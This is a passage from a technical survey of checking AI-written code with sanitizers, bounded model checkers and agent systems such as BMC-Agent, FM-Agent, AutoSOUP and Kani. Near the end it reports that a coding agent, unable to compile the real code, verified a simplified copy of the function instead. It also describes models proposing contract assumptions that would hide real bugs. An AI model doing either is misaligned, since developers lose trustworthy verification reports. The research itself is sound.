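Among programs that passed all their tests, the ranking reverses, with sanitizers flagging 14 of 764 model programs (1.8%) and 27 of 748 human programs (3.6%). A program can break a safety rule and still print the right answer, just as `make_ramp` can write past its block without visible harm. These counts are too small to show that model code is safer once it passes its tests. Only 19% of the tested model programs passed all their tests, and those probably solved easier problems.

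In the same counts, 600 of the 614 model programs that sanitizers flagged had also failed a test. A team that merges only code that passes its tests would have rejected 98% of the flagged programs without a sanitizer.

Mahmud and colleagues also tried putting two clean human solutions in the prompt as examples. On a sample of the problems, the sanitizer rate fell from 16.8% to 12.9%, but the experiment was too small to rule out chance.

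### Static warnings and program length

Cppcheck flagged model and human code at similar rates, mainly because its warnings depended on program length. An increase of one standard deviation in length multiplied the odds of a warning by about six. For programs of equal length, the odds for model code were 0.68 times those for human code.

Mahmud and colleagues conclude that static analysis alone gives a false sense of security. Their settings contributed to this result. They had switched on Cppcheck's style checks, and most findings concerned code quality, such as a variable that is set but never used. But counting only memory-bounds warnings would not have singled out model code either, since Cppcheck gave one for 5.2% of the human programs, 0.3% of Llama's and none of Gemma's or Qwen's.

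All these figures come from short, self-contained contest programs. Other code can go wrong in more ways. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025), a large comparison across several languages, found that AI-generated code more often contained high-risk weaknesses such as command injection and hard-coded secrets. The sanitizers and ESBMC do not check for either.

### The header line that stopped ESBMC

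At first, ESBMC could not parse 56.5% of the programs. The main cause was one line:

```cpp
#include <bits/stdc++.h>
```

The header `bits/stdc++.h` comes with the GCC compiler and includes the whole standard library. Contest programmers like it because it saves typing. It conflicts with ESBMC's own library models, so ESBMC could not parse any program that included it.

Mahmud and colleagues replaced the line with the usual separate headers, removed calls that speed up input and output, and added braces around some loop bodies. None of these edits changes what a program computes.

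| Author | Used the header | Not parsed, before and after edits | Reached a verdict, before and after edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 22.7%, 22.7% | 33.3%, 33.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.0% | 51.5%, 27.4% | 26.4%, 38.8% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 58.8% | 69.2%, 30.5% | 16.5%, 34.1% |
| Human | 84.1% | 89.9%, 21.5% | 7.1%, 58.9% |
| All | 38% | 56.5%, 26.0% | 21.7%, 39.9% |

Without the edits, a comparison of human and model code would have covered only about 120 of the 1,695 human programs. With the edits, ESBMC reached a verdict on 39.9% of all programs, timed out on 34% and still could not parse 26%. The verdicts also depended on how busy the machine was, and two runs with identical settings disagreed on more than 500 programs.

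### Violations on inputs that never occur

Among programs with a verdict and at least one test, model code had lower odds of an ESBMC violation than human code (odds ratio 0.75, 95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.92), the opposite of the sanitizer result. Mahmud and colleagues treat this comparison as descriptive only, because ESBMC reached a verdict on a much larger share of the human programs than of the models' programs.

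ESBMC also leaves inputs unconstrained, whereas contest problems set limits on them. Contest programs rarely check these limits because the organisers guarantee that the inputs comply. Of the 2,058 programs in which ESBMC found a violation, 1,261 had an arithmetic overflow, and many of the counterexamples use numbers that the problem rules out. The 60.1% violation rate for accepted human solutions therefore does not measure how many of them are defective.

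ESBMC found violations in 56.9% of the model programs it decided here, similar to the rates in FormAI, but it flagged human programs at least as often. As Mahmud and colleagues point out, a high ESBMC rate is weak evidence of risks specific to model-written code. The FormAI results should be read with the same caution.

One of their examples is meant to show ESBMC catching an error that every other check missed. Gemma wrote the program for a problem called "Bear and Raspberry". In outline, it does this:

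```cpp
int n, c;
cin >> n >> c;
vector<int> x(n);
// read n numbers into x
for (int d = 0; d < n - 1; ++d) {
    // compare x[d] with x[d + 1]
}
```

ESBMC's counterexample sets `n` to −2,147,483,648, the smallest `int`. Subtracting 1 then overflows, which is undefined behaviour. Neither static analyzer warned about this, and no public test used that value.

However, the real program should stop before it reaches the subtraction. The third line creates a vector, a resizable array, with `n` elements. Vector sizes are unsigned, so on a 64-bit machine this `n` becomes 2⁶⁴ − 2³¹, or about 18 quintillion. GCC's vector constructor, defined in the GNU source file *stl vector*, first compares the requested size with a maximum, which is about 2.3 quintillion for `int` elements, and throws an exception if the size is larger.

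Every negative `n` converts to a number above that maximum. Any `n` that gets past the third line is therefore zero or more, so `n - 1` cannot overflow, and the report is a false alarm with GNU's current library.

ESBMC probably missed the exception because it checked its own model of `vector` instead of GNU's code. That model had known gaps, since ESBMC's *CPP Support* page lists only 133 of 149 vector tests as passing in June 2024. Presumably the model accepts a negative size without throwing an exception.

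### How far the tools overlap

Mahmud and colleagues compared ESBMC with the sanitizers on the 4,962 programs that ran at least one test. The counts below are calculated from their figures.

| ESBMC result | Sanitizers found a violation | Sanitizers found none |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | 120 | 1,160 |
| No violation within the bound | 99 | 783 |
| No verdict | 438 | 2,362 |

They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of programs that both tools flagged by the number that at least one flagged. The index was 0.07 (120 out of 1,817), where 1 would mean that the tools flagged exactly the same programs.

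Timeouts and parse failures explain only part of this. Among the programs on which ESBMC reached a verdict, it found a violation in 55% of those the sanitizers flagged at run time and in 60% of those that ran cleanly.

ESBMC flagged 1,160 programs that testing did not. Some of them may fail on permitted inputs that the public tests did not include, but others fail only on inputs that the problem excludes. Nobody has separated the two groups, so how many defects testing missed is unknown. ESBMC also failed to flag 537 programs that the sanitizers flagged, but it reached no verdict on 438 of them, so the tools gave contradictory verdicts on only 99.

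### An overflow after two billion steps

One of those 99 programs is Gemma's answer to a problem called "Divisor Subtraction". The task is to subtract the smallest prime divisor of `n` from `n`, repeat until `n` reaches 0, and print the number of subtractions. In outline, the program does this:

```cpp
int count = 0;
while (n != 0) {
    // set d to the smallest prime divisor of n
    n -= d;
    count++;
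}
```

If `n` is even, every step subtracts 2, so the answer is half of `n`. A blog post that reproduces the problem, *Codeforce 1076B Divisor Subtraction 2/5*, gives the largest permitted `n` as 10 billion. The count must then reach 5 billion, but an `int` can hold only about 2.1 billion. This overflow is a real defect on permitted inputs, and UBSan reported it on three of the eight test inputs.

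ESBMC reported success because ten iterations take `count` no higher than 10. Reaching the overflow would take more than two billion copies of the loop body, so no practical bound would reach it. Even a modest increase in the bound can leave ESBMC finding violations in fewer programs. When Mahmud and colleagues ran the unedited programs with a bound of 20 and a limit of 120 seconds, ESBMC found violations in 832 programs, down from 1,103.

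Unwinding assertions would at least have shown that the loop could run past the bound. An interval analysis with widening could have found the defect itself, by warning that `count++` may overflow.

The program would probably also fail an ordinary test. When `n` is 10 billion, `count` typically wraps around and the program prints 705,032,704. The contest also allows only two seconds per test, which is probably too short for billions of steps. The example shows what a bounded check can miss, but the 14 model programs that passed every test but broke a safety rule are better evidence of what sanitizers add to testing.

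### What each method can catch

`make_ramp` contains three defects, and different methods are suited to finding them. ASan would catch the write past the end on any successful call with a non-negative `n`, even when an ordinary test passes. UBSan would catch the overflow only if a test used a huge `n`, and few people would write such a test. The null-pointer write would appear only if memory ran out during a test. ESBMC needs no test inputs and can find all three defects within one iteration.

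Bounded model checking is therefore most useful for failures that an unusual input triggers within a few steps. Testing with sanitizers is better for failures that appear only after many steps on an ordinary input, and for code that a model checker cannot parse or finish analyzing.

Neither ESBMC nor the sanitizers checked whether the programs gave the right answers. Of the 3,203 model-generated programs that failed at least one test, 2,603 (81%) triggered no sanitizer report. Most of these presumably ran too slowly or computed the wrong answer without breaking a safety rule.

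Code that passes functional tests can also have many more problems than it did in this study. According to *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026), about half of the model-written web servers that worked correctly in BaxBench were still open to attack. Web servers take input from strangers, and their weaknesses often don't involve memory or arithmetic.

### What human reviewers miss

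No published experiment seems to compare what people find when reviewing model-written code with the results of a sanitizer or model checker. The available evidence is less direct.

*The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* cites an experiment in which people solved security-related programming tasks with an AI assistant. They wrote less secure code than people without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites research that found developers trust generated code too much and skip critical review.

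*AI Code in the Wild* (2025) uses a detector to separate AI-generated from human-written changes in 1,000 leading GitHub repositories. AI-introduced defects lasted longer and spread to more files and repositories where review was shallow. This is a correlation, and projects with shallow review may differ in other ways, such as having fewer maintainers. Careful review is not fully reliable, since the two experts in the Steering study often disagreed about which programs were secure.

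Having a model review the code may not solve this. Amro and Alalfi (2025), in *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, tested GitHub's automated reviewer on code with known vulnerabilities. It often missed serious ones, such as database queries that an attacker could alter, and mostly commented on style and spelling. Current reviewers may well do better.

Knowing what inputs to expect gives a human reviewer one advantage over ESBMC as Mahmud and colleagues ran it. Someone who had read the two contest problems could immediately dismiss the negative `n` in the first program and might notice that an `int` is too small for the count in the second. A harness could give ESBMC the same input limits, but someone would have to write one for each program.

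## BMC-Agent and model-written harnesses for C

The contest programs were complete, so ESBMC could start at `main` and follow each one to its end. Most code that models write is part of a larger program. An operating system kernel has hundreds of functions, and a single formula covering all of them is usually too big to solve. A bounded model checker can check the functions one at a time, but each function needs a precondition, stubs for the functions it calls and a bound for every loop. Model-written code usually comes without these.

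Supplying them by hand is slow. *AutoSOUP* (Amusuo, Le Lievre and colleagues, 2026) cites a report from Amazon Web Services in which verifying 1,500 lines of code took about one person-month. At that rate, verifying the kernel of VibeOS, a small operating system for ARM processors, would take about ten person-months, since it has about 15,000 lines. The developer of VibeOS says in *VibeOS, an aarch64 Operating System built completely in Claude Code* that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, wrote all the code and that he doesn't know systems development. He may therefore be unable to say what each function expects of its callers.

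Sun and colleagues built BMC-Agent, which uses language models to propose missing contracts, settings and test programs. A solver, a compiler or an actual run then checks each proposal where possible. The system used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and its usual model checker was CBMC.

### Setting up a check

BMC-Agent first infers a contract for every function. The model reads the function's body to learn what its operations need, and some of its call sites to learn what callers pass, what they test beforehand and how they use the result.

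The call sites matter because a contract drawn from the body alone can turn a bug into a requirement. A model that sees only the body of `make_ramp` might conclude that the function is supposed to write `n` + 1 integers. A caller that uses only `n` of them suggests that the function should write only `n`.

A second agent then configures the check by setting the loop bounds and time limit and choosing which optional properties to check. Checking every property everywhere would produce too many reports, since some code relies on unsigned numbers wrapping around. The agent also decides which called functions to include in full and which to replace with stubs that may return anything their postconditions allow.

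Ordinary code, not a model, then turns the contract and these settings into a harness.

### From "not null" to "four readable bytes"

Sun and colleagues illustrate the process with the unchecked byte-reading helper from VibeOS and the packet parser they wrote around it. This is a shortened and slightly rearranged version:

```c
uint32_t read_u32(const uint8_t *p) {
    return p[0] | p[1] << 8 | p[2] << 16 | (uint32_t)p[3] << 24;
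}

uint32_t decode_header(const uint8_t *buf, size_t len) {
    uint32_t i, count, sum = 0;
    if (len >= 8) {
        count = read_u32(buf + 4);
        if (len >= 8 + (uint64_t)count * 4)
            for (i = 0; i < count; i++)
                sum += read_u32(buf + 8 + (uint64_t)i * 4);
    }
    return sum;
}
```

BMC-Agent arrives at a contract for `read_u32` in five steps:

1. The model proposes the precondition `p != NULL`.
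2. CBMC returns a counterexample in which `p` is not null but points to fewer than four readable bytes, so reading `p[3]` is out of bounds.
3. BMC-Agent looks for a caller that could pass such a pointer and finds none in the program.
4. The model proposes a stronger precondition, `valid_range(p, 0, 4)`, which means that four bytes starting at `p` are readable.
5. CBMC proves `read_u32` safe under this precondition, and every caller now has to establish it.

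`decode_header` does establish it. The first call reads bytes 4 to 7, which are in bounds because `len` is at least 8. In the loop, the last byte read is at index 8 + 4i + 3. Because i is less than `count`, this index is below 8 + 4 × `count`, which the second test ensures is at most `len`. Every read is therefore in bounds if `buf` holds `len` bytes. That condition becomes part of the contract for `decode_header`, and code outside the project could still violate it by overstating the length.

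### Deciding whether a counterexample is real

Step 3 is the hard part on a large program, because a function checked alone fails on many inputs that it never receives. BMC-Agent merges counterexamples that concern the same function and type of property, then puts each remaining one through up to four tests:

- It replaces the stubs with the real functions, fixes the inputs to the values in the counterexample and runs the model checker again. If the failure disappears, it depended on a value that the real functions don't return.
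- It works upwards through the callers, asking the solver at each call whether the caller can pass the values in question. It checks each call separately, so a chain of possible calls does not prove that one execution can make all of them.
- A model writes a program that starts from the highest caller in the chain and tries to reproduce the failure. BMC-Agent compiles and runs it, and ignores crashes that occur before the call to the function under check.
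- A model reads the code and judges whether the failure could happen on the deployed system. It might reject a case that needs an impossible hardware state or a global variable that the real system always initialises.

In the final test, fixed rules first reject some known kinds of false alarm, and the model then judges the rest without a solver. Relying on the model's judgment carries the same risk of dismissing real bugs as in the Eva experiment on the Linux kernel.

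### Assumptions that delete a bug

When BMC-Agent rejects a counterexample, it strengthens a contract to prevent the same counterexample from recurring. This is the most dangerous step because a wrong assumption in the contract hides real failures as well as false ones.

Suppose the code above lacked the cast to `uint64_t` in the second test. A packet could then set `count` to 1,073,741,824, and `count * 4` would wrap around to 0. An eight-byte packet would pass the test, and the loop would read past the end of the packet. CBMC would report this while checking `decode_header`. A model trying to clear the report could add a guarantee to the contract of `read_u32` that the function never returns more than 1000. `decode_header` would then pass with the bug still in it, because CBMC would be using a stub for `read_u32` instead of the real function.

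Sun and colleagues define when such a change is admissible. The change adds one clause, either to the precondition of the function under check or to the postcondition of a function it calls, and has to meet four conditions:

- Effective: the clause excludes the counterexample that prompted it.
- Satisfiable: at least one input, or one return value, still meets the contract. Otherwise every check would pass because there would be nothing left to check.
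- Non-deleting: if the clause excludes any other counterexample, validation has already classified that one as spurious.
- Justified: no observed caller can reach the function in a state that breaks the clause. If the clause is a promise about a called function, that function's code cannot break it.

The promise that `read_u32` returns at most 1000 is effective and satisfiable but not justified, because a solver can find four bytes that make the function return 1,073,741,824.

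A counterexample is realizable if an observed caller can supply its inputs and the real called functions can return the values in it. A lemma guarantees that any change admissible under the rule keeps every realizable counterexample and removes others only if validation has judged them. The first part follows from justification, which ensures that any inputs and return values the program can actually produce satisfy the new clause, so the clause cannot exclude them.

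BMC-Agent enforces three of the conditions. Each clause is effective by construction. To test satisfiability, the tool places an assertion that always fails after the assumptions. If the model checker reports the failure, some input reached the assertion. If it doesn't, the assumptions probably contradict each other. To test justification, the tool asserts the clause at the observed call sites, or where the called function returns, and uses the solver to look for a violation.

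It does not enforce the non-deleting condition, because the condition covers every possible counterexample and the model checker lists only some of them. A new clause can therefore remove a failure that nobody has seen. By the lemma, no observed caller could have triggered that failure, but outside code might. This matters for a public function such as `read_u32`.

The guarantee has other gaps. It covers only callers that BMC-Agent has found, and call graphs often miss calls made through function pointers. The solver's justification check is also bounded. The rule applies only to changes to a contract, not to its first draft. Checking the callers should reveal whether the first precondition is too strong, since callers have to establish it, but a public function with no callers in the project gets no such check.

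One practical safeguard is a negative control, which means running the check on a case that should fail and confirming that it does. *Function Contracts for Bounded Model Checking of C Programs* (2026) recommends negative controls after they exposed two defects in that project.

### 600 functions of VibeOS

Sun and colleagues ran BMC-Agent on 600 VibeOS functions. At first, 546 of the harnesses compiled, and an agent repaired all but one of the others. Validation and merging then removed most of the counterexamples.

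| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Counterexamples from the model checker | 3,670 |
| After merging similar ones | 785 |
| Reached the final realism test | 161 |
| Reported as candidate bugs | 43 |
| Confirmed by reading the source | 21 |

The 21 confirmed bugs are in 13 functions. The runs took 14.1 hours in total and cost about $90, or $0.15 per function. The cost is an estimate, because the researchers had logs for only 43% of the model calls.

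A developer would have had to read 43 reports to find 21 bugs, a much better ratio than most of the analyzers discussed so far would give. The number of real bugs among the roughly 700 discarded groups is unknown. During the same runs, BMC-Agent rejected 95 proposed contract changes over 611 rounds of refinement, so models propose unacceptable assumptions fairly often.

The confirmed bugs vary in how much they matter for security. Three of the 13 functions load program files. An attacker could use a malicious file to exploit an out-of-bounds write in these functions, but would gain little, because VibeOS has no memory protection and any program can already do anything once it runs. A damaged file could still crash the system. Bugs in the code that handles network packets would normally matter more, but networking in VibeOS works only in an emulator.

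### FM-Agent and reasoning in English

*FM-Agent* (Ding, Wang and Chen, 2026) differs in having a language model do the reasoning as well. It writes its contracts in English, starting with the functions at the top of the program and working down, and derives each contract mainly from what the function's callers expect.

If a function F has n callers, and caller i guarantees Pᵢ before the call and relies on Qᵢ afterwards, the contract combines them like this:

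P = P₁ ∨ … ∨ Pₙ and Q = Q₁ ∧ … ∧ Qₙ

The function has to accept whatever any caller may pass, and its result has to satisfy every caller. Since the conditions are in English, a model combines them.

The model then works through the function block by block, using what is true before each block to state what is true after it. If its statement after the last block does not imply the postcondition, FM-Agent records a possible bug. It then makes up to ten attempts to write a test that triggers the bug, and reports the bug only if one succeeds.

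One example comes from Claude's C Compiler, which Claude agents wrote in Rust. Its function `from_keyword` decides whether a word is a C keyword. To save time, it first rejects any word that does not start with one of 16 letters, so it wrongly rejects `nullptr`. A contract generated from the function's code included the 16-letter rule, which would have hidden the bug. The contract generated from its callers required the function to recognise the keywords of every C standard up to C23. FM-Agent found the mismatch and wrote a short C program that triggered the error.

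Ding and colleagues don't claim that this reasoning is sound. In a preliminary test, Claude Code correctly predicted the output of small functions in 438 of 444 cases, which is accurate enough to find bugs but not to prove that there are none.

Sun and colleagues ran both systems on the VibeOS kernel and reviewed the reports by hand.

| | FM-Agent | BMC-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate bugs | 120 | 43 |
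| Confirmed bugs | 20 | 21 |
| Functions with a confirmed bug | 20 | 13 |
| Confirmed: overflow, truncation and similar | 11 | 13 |
| Confirmed: array bounds and pointers | 2 | 7 |
| Confirmed: broken API contract or wrong order of steps | 6 | 0 |
| Confirmed: packet format | 1 | 1 |

FM-Agent's six API bugs are the kind that a check for safety properties misses. In one, the function that plays sound returns a success code even though it failed to submit part of the audio. No overflow or bad memory access occurs, so finding the bug requires knowing what the return value should mean.

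Only four functions appear on both lists. FM-Agent also had confirmed numeric bugs in nine functions where BMC-Agent had no confirmed bugs, although a model checker should be best at finding numeric errors. One of the nine, `read32`, lacks the cast that `read_u32` above applies to its last byte. Without the cast, shifting a byte of 128 or more into the sign bit is undefined behaviour, though common compilers still produce the intended number. BMC-Agent may have missed these bugs because the relevant check was off, a contract was too strong or validation discarded the counterexample. Whatever the reason, the lack of a report from BMC-Agent is not good evidence that a function is correct.

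Comparing the shares of candidates confirmed, 49% for BMC-Agent and 17% for FM-Agent, is probably unfair. Sun and colleagues say the released version of FM-Agent has no equivalent of BMC-Agent's replay step, so many of FM-Agent's 120 candidates may never have triggered a failing test. Ding and colleagues count 23 VibeOS bugs after running their own tests, close to the 20 that Sun and colleagues confirmed. Sun and colleagues, who built BMC-Agent, also judged the reports from both systems.

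### Removing parts of BMC-Agent

Sun and colleagues tested which parts of BMC-Agent matter by switching them off one at a time on 47 VibeOS functions, which contain 11 of the 21 confirmed bugs.

| Version | Candidates | Confirmed bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 26 | 11 |
| Without running test programs | 18 | 7 |
| Without the realism test | 11 | 1 |
| With fixed settings for every function | 6 | 2 |

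Removing the realism test led to fewer candidates, even though the test filters candidates out. According to Sun and colleagues, the test also tells the model how to repair a contract, so removing it affects the later checks. Using fixed settings hurt the results nearly as much, which suggests that they depend heavily on choosing which checks and called functions to include.

The comparison favours the full system because the confirmed column counts only bugs from the original results. If a reduced version finds a different bug, that bug isn't counted, and a model's proposals can vary from run to run. This probably doesn't explain the fall from 11 to 1, but it makes the smaller difference for the test programs less certain.

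### Claude's C Compiler

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 Claude agents wrote this compiler in two weeks for just under $20,000. The compiler has about 100,000 lines, can build a bootable Linux kernel, and passes 99% of most compiler test suites.

BMC-Agent, using Kani as its model checker, found seven defects in the compiler. FM-Agent found 522 defects in four model-written systems, 339 of them in the compiler. Of those 339, 111 concern wrong intermediate code, 68 wrong output from compiled programs, 39 wrong or missing error messages, and 14 compiler crashes or hangs.

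The difference is mostly in what the two systems look for. A bug in a compiler written in safe Rust rarely causes a memory error. It is more likely to make the compiler produce the wrong program, which breaks no default safety property. FM-Agent can detect this by compiling a test program with both Claude's compiler and GCC and comparing the results. The evidence for the bugs it found is also more direct, because each has a failing test, whereas Sun and colleagues confirmed their seven bugs from Kani's counterexamples and the source code.

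Deriving contracts from callers seems to have helped FM-Agent. A simpler version, which generated contracts from the code and asked the model directly whether each function met its contract, found only 57 bugs in the compiler. This version changed both the contracts and the reasoning, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The full version used 3.4 billion tokens on the four systems, or about 400,000 per function.

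### Human-written drivers

Each of the 29 Linux driver programs in one test contains an error location that some execution reaches, and the task is to find such an execution. CBMC alone succeeded on 10 programs. BMC-Agent, using CBMC as its model checker, succeeded on 18, including those 10. CPAchecker, which checks a simplified version of a program and adds detail where needed, succeeded on 13.

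All 29 programs contain a reachable error, so this test can't reveal false alarms. On 27 smaller tasks based on aws-c-common, 20 of them without a bug, BMC-Agent and plain CBMC performed equally well and raised no false alarms. BMC-Agent included all the called functions in full on these tasks, so the solver received essentially the same problem from both tools. BMC-Agent has an advantage when a program is too large to check whole.

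BMC-Agent has also found defects in software that people wrote and maintain. By late November 2026, Linux maintainers had merged 14 of the 42 fixes that Sun and colleagues proposed. These merges are the best evidence that the reports are useful, because the maintainers reviewed the patches independently.

### AutoSOUP and the choice of what to preserve

AutoSOUP also writes harnesses for CBMC but looks only for memory-safety errors. Amusuo and colleagues tested it on four human-written embedded operating systems (Zephyr, RIOT, Contiki-NG and FreeRTOS), so the results show how well it works on C systems code but not on model-written code in particular.

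Their harnesses do not try to reproduce everything the surrounding program does. They keep the behaviour that could cause a bad memory access and simplify the rest. AutoSOUP makes three choices for each function:

- For the scope, it starts with the file that contains the function and can add the files that file calls into, as long as CBMC still finishes in time. Stubs for everything else return any value of the right type.
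- For the loop bounds, it starts at one and looks for memory checks that CBMC never reached. It raises a bound if this lets CBMC reach such a check, or if a model judges that more iterations could make a nearby access fail.
- For the environment, a model proposes an assumption that removes each reported violation. AutoSOUP then examines the callers to see whether they guarantee it. If a caller can break the assumption and cause the error, AutoSOUP reports a bug.

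Amusuo and colleagues show how small a harmful assumption can be. Their example is a loop with the same mistake as `make_ramp`, which writes one element too many to an array of ten. The number of elements comes from another function. CBMC finds no error if the stub for that function returns only numbers below 10, but it finds the write past the end if the stub can also return 10.

AutoSOUP checks mechanically that the harness compiles, that it calls the intended function, and that a new assumption does not reduce the number of lines or properties checked. These checks catch an assumption that blocks part of the code, but they would miss the assumption `n <= 1000` in `make_ramp`, which rules out the overflow while leaving every line reachable. Catching that requires examining the callers, and AutoSOUP has a language model do it. BMC-Agent uses a solver for this instead, which is safer as long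 as the solver's model of the callers is accurate.

With GPT-5.3-Codex, AutoSOUP produced valid harnesses for 93% of 57 functions that had contained known vulnerabilities. On 84 randomly chosen functions, 92% of the harnesses were valid, but only 75% of the runs finished successfully. OpenAI's Codex agent, given the goal and the criteria but no method, produced valid harnesses for only 32% of the 57 functions. When it couldn't get the real code to compile or the check to finish, it often wrote a simplified copy of the function and verified that instead.

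AutoSOUP's harnesses exposed 40 of 60 known vulnerabilities, compared with 17 for Codex. Inaccurate models of the environment, including assumptions that ruled out the vulnerable state, caused 14 of Codex's misses and two of AutoSOUP's. The researchers reviewed some of AutoSOUP's other reports and confirmed 20 new vulnerabilities. In one, RIOT copied text into a buffer without checking the text's length, and AutoSOUP traced the text back to a public function that did not check the length either.

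AutoSOUP averaged 2.2 hours and $3 per function on the 57 targets, about 20 times BMC-Agent's estimated cost on VibeOS. The code and the language models differ, so the ratio is only a rough guide. AutoSOUP spent most of the time on the environment because it handles the reported violations one at a time.

FreeRTOS's maintainers have written their own harnesses, so AutoSOUP's can be compared with them directly. For a function that reads the options in a TCP packet, both harnesses assume that the packet is long enough to hold its Ethernet, IP and TCP headers. The maintainers' harness replaces the helper functions with stubs and checks 33 lines. AutoSOUP's harness includes two of the helpers and checks 107 lines. AutoSOUP also set the loop bound to 2 instead of 41, because it found no memory access that depended on further iterations.

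## Kani and model-written harnesses for Rust

Much of the checking in BMC-Agent and AutoSOUP targets memory errors, because any C function can write out of bounds. Rust's ownership and borrowing rules prevent most such errors at compile time, so a checker for Rust can focus on the errors that remain. The best-known bounded model checker for Rust is Kani, an open-source tool from Amazon Web Services. People wrote most of the code that Kani has checked in published work, and most of the code used to test HarnessLLM and KaPilot, two systems in which language models write Kani's harnesses and contracts.

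### What can still fail after Rust compiles

The Rust version of `make_ramp` compiles but panics on its last iteration. Correcting the loop leaves a functional error, because the conversion `i as i32` turns the index 2,147,483,648 into a negative number. Rust allows this, but the caller presumably doesn't want it.

Arithmetic can also overflow. By default, a debug build panics on overflow, but an optimised release build silently wraps the result, so the program users run can behave differently from the one developers tested. Finally, `unsafe` code can still cause undefined behaviour.

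### From a harness to a CBMC query

A Kani harness is an ordinary Rust function with a few annotations:

```rust
#[kani::proof]
#[kani::unwind(12)]
fn check_make_ramp() {
    let n: usize = kani::any();
    let k: usize = kani::any();
    kani::assume(k < n && n <= 10);
    let a = make_ramp(n);
    assert!(a[k] == k as i32);
}
```

`kani::any` and `kani::assume` play the same roles as `any_int` and `assume` in the C harness for `make_ramp`. Delmas, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Kani*, describe what happens when a developer runs `cargo kani`:

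1. Rust's own compiler checks the program and translates it into MIR, a simpler intermediate form that still records every type.
2. Kani inserts checks for panics and some kinds of undefined behaviour.
3. Kani translates the result into the format that CBMC, the C model checker, reads.
4. CBMC unrolls the loops, builds a formula and passes it to a solver.
5. Kani matches each verdict to a line of the Rust source.

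Kani starts from MIR because later stages of compilation discard useful facts, such as that a `bool` is always 0 or 1.

Kani should report an out-of-bounds index on the faulty `make_ramp`, for instance with `n` = 1 and `i` = 1. With the loop corrected, the harness should pass for every `n` up to 10. The unwinding bound of 12 covers the 11 iterations the faulty loop can make. The harness misses the conversion error, both because `n` is never large enough to trigger it and because the assertion makes the same conversion.

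Even if a harness contains no assertions, Kani checks for overflow, division by zero, out-of-bounds indices, invalid pointers and calls to `unwrap` on a missing value. A check for uninitialised memory is optional because it slows the solver down.

### Contracts instead of unrolling

Delmas and colleagues illustrate contracts with a function that computes the greatest common divisor of `x` and `y`. It comes from Firecracker, Amazon's software for running small virtual machines. The function copies `x` and `y` into `a` and `b`, runs this loop and returns `a`:

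```rust
while b != 0 {
    let t = b;
    b = a % b;
    a = t;
}
```

For 64-bit numbers the loop runs at most 93 times, so a bound of 94 covers every execution. But the unrolled formula is so large that the check did not finish within an hour.

A loop contract replaces the unrolling with k-induction for k = 1. The developer supplies an invariant to exclude impossible starting values. Here, the invariant is that `a` is positive and that `a` and `b` have the same common divisors as `x` and `y`. Kani checks that the invariant holds when the loop starts and that each iteration preserves it. The contract also names `b` as a quantity that shrinks with every iteration and never drops below zero, which proves that the loop ends. The whole check took 0.54 seconds and covers all positive 64-bit inputs.

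An unbounded proof covers any number of iterations, but it proves only that the function meets its contract. This function's postcondition requires only a positive result, so a function that always returned 1 would satisfy it. The invariant implies that the result divides both inputs, but the solver Z3 could not derive this automatically.

Once Kani has checked a function against its contract, it can use the contract in place of the function when checking callers. It verifies that the caller meets the precondition, then continues with an arbitrary result that satisfies the postcondition. For a Firecracker function that calls the divisor function, this cut the checking time from hours to seconds. The caller divides by the result, so knowing that the result is positive is enough to rule out division by zero.

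Kani also lets users replace code with stubs, but it does not check the stubs against the code they replace. Firecracker's harnesses replace the system clock with a stub that returns arbitrary times but never goes backwards.

### Eleven bugs and 153 proofs

Delmas and colleagues report eleven bugs in four production codebases and say that testing and fuzzing missed them. Fuzzing runs a program on many automatically generated inputs. However, their table lists fuzzing for only four of the eleven bugs, and it found one of those in under a minute and missed the other three.

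The three bugs that fuzzing missed are good evidence for Kani. One was in s2n-quic, Amazon's implementation of the QUIC network protocol, in a function that calculates how much data fits into a packet. Almost 17 million fuzzing runs found nothing, but Kani found a failing assertion in 20 seconds. The failure occurs near the size at which the length field grows from one byte to two, and random inputs rarely land there. Another was a rounding error in Firecracker that let a virtual machine exceed its data limit by up to 0.01% if its requests arrived with particular timing.

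Six of the eleven bugs were in Hifitime, a library for precise time calculations. Its author began with 11 harnesses that checked only for panics. Later, 57 of 158 automatically generated harnesses exceeded a 60-second limit, largely because Kani had to unroll the same loop inside every caller. Contracts removed much of this repetition and allowed checks of results as well as panics. The library now has 153 functional proofs, such as a proof that addition gives the same result in either order.

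One of these proofs exposed a subtraction that should have been an addition, which gave wrong values for durations below minus one century. An existing test listed the wrong value as the expected result, probably because someone had copied it from the program's output. The contract caught the error because the contract was based on the documented format of a duration, not on the code.

An AI coding assistant drafted the Hifitime contracts, and a researcher chose the functions and reviewed the drafts. Delmas and colleagues argue that nobody needs to trust such contracts, because Kani checks each one against the code. This protects against false contracts, but not against true contracts that are too weak. The three failed drafts they describe are weak evidence for the claim, because none contained a false statement about the code. Two made the solver time out, and one did not compile.

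### The standard library campaign

The largest use of Kani is a public effort to verify Rust's standard library, which contains about 7,500 unsafe functions. Delmas and colleagues say the effort verifies over 16,000 harnesses per code change. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (Cook, Delmas and colleagues, 2026) gives more precise figures. A tool called Autoharness generated 16,748 harnesses, each of which calls one function with arbitrary arguments. Kani verified 11,970 of them, about 35% of the library's 33,955 functions. The other 4,778 failed for reasons including timeouts and unsupported features.

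The success rate depends heavily on the kind of function. The percentages and the counts for other safe functions below are calculated from the paper's figures.

| Kind of function | Harnesses | Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 4,645 | 806 (17%) |
| Safe, but uses unsafe code inside | 1,126 | 970 (86%) |
| Other safe functions | 10,977 | 10,194 (93%) |

Kani therefore had its lowest success rate on unsafe functions, for which Rust's compiler guarantees the least. This is partly because an unsafe function usually relies on its callers to meet some condition, and a harness with arbitrary arguments breaks that condition. Such functions need contracts, but only 184 of the 806 verified unsafe functions had one. The other 622 passed with no precondition, so either they are harmless or they can cause a kind of undefined behaviour that Kani does not check.

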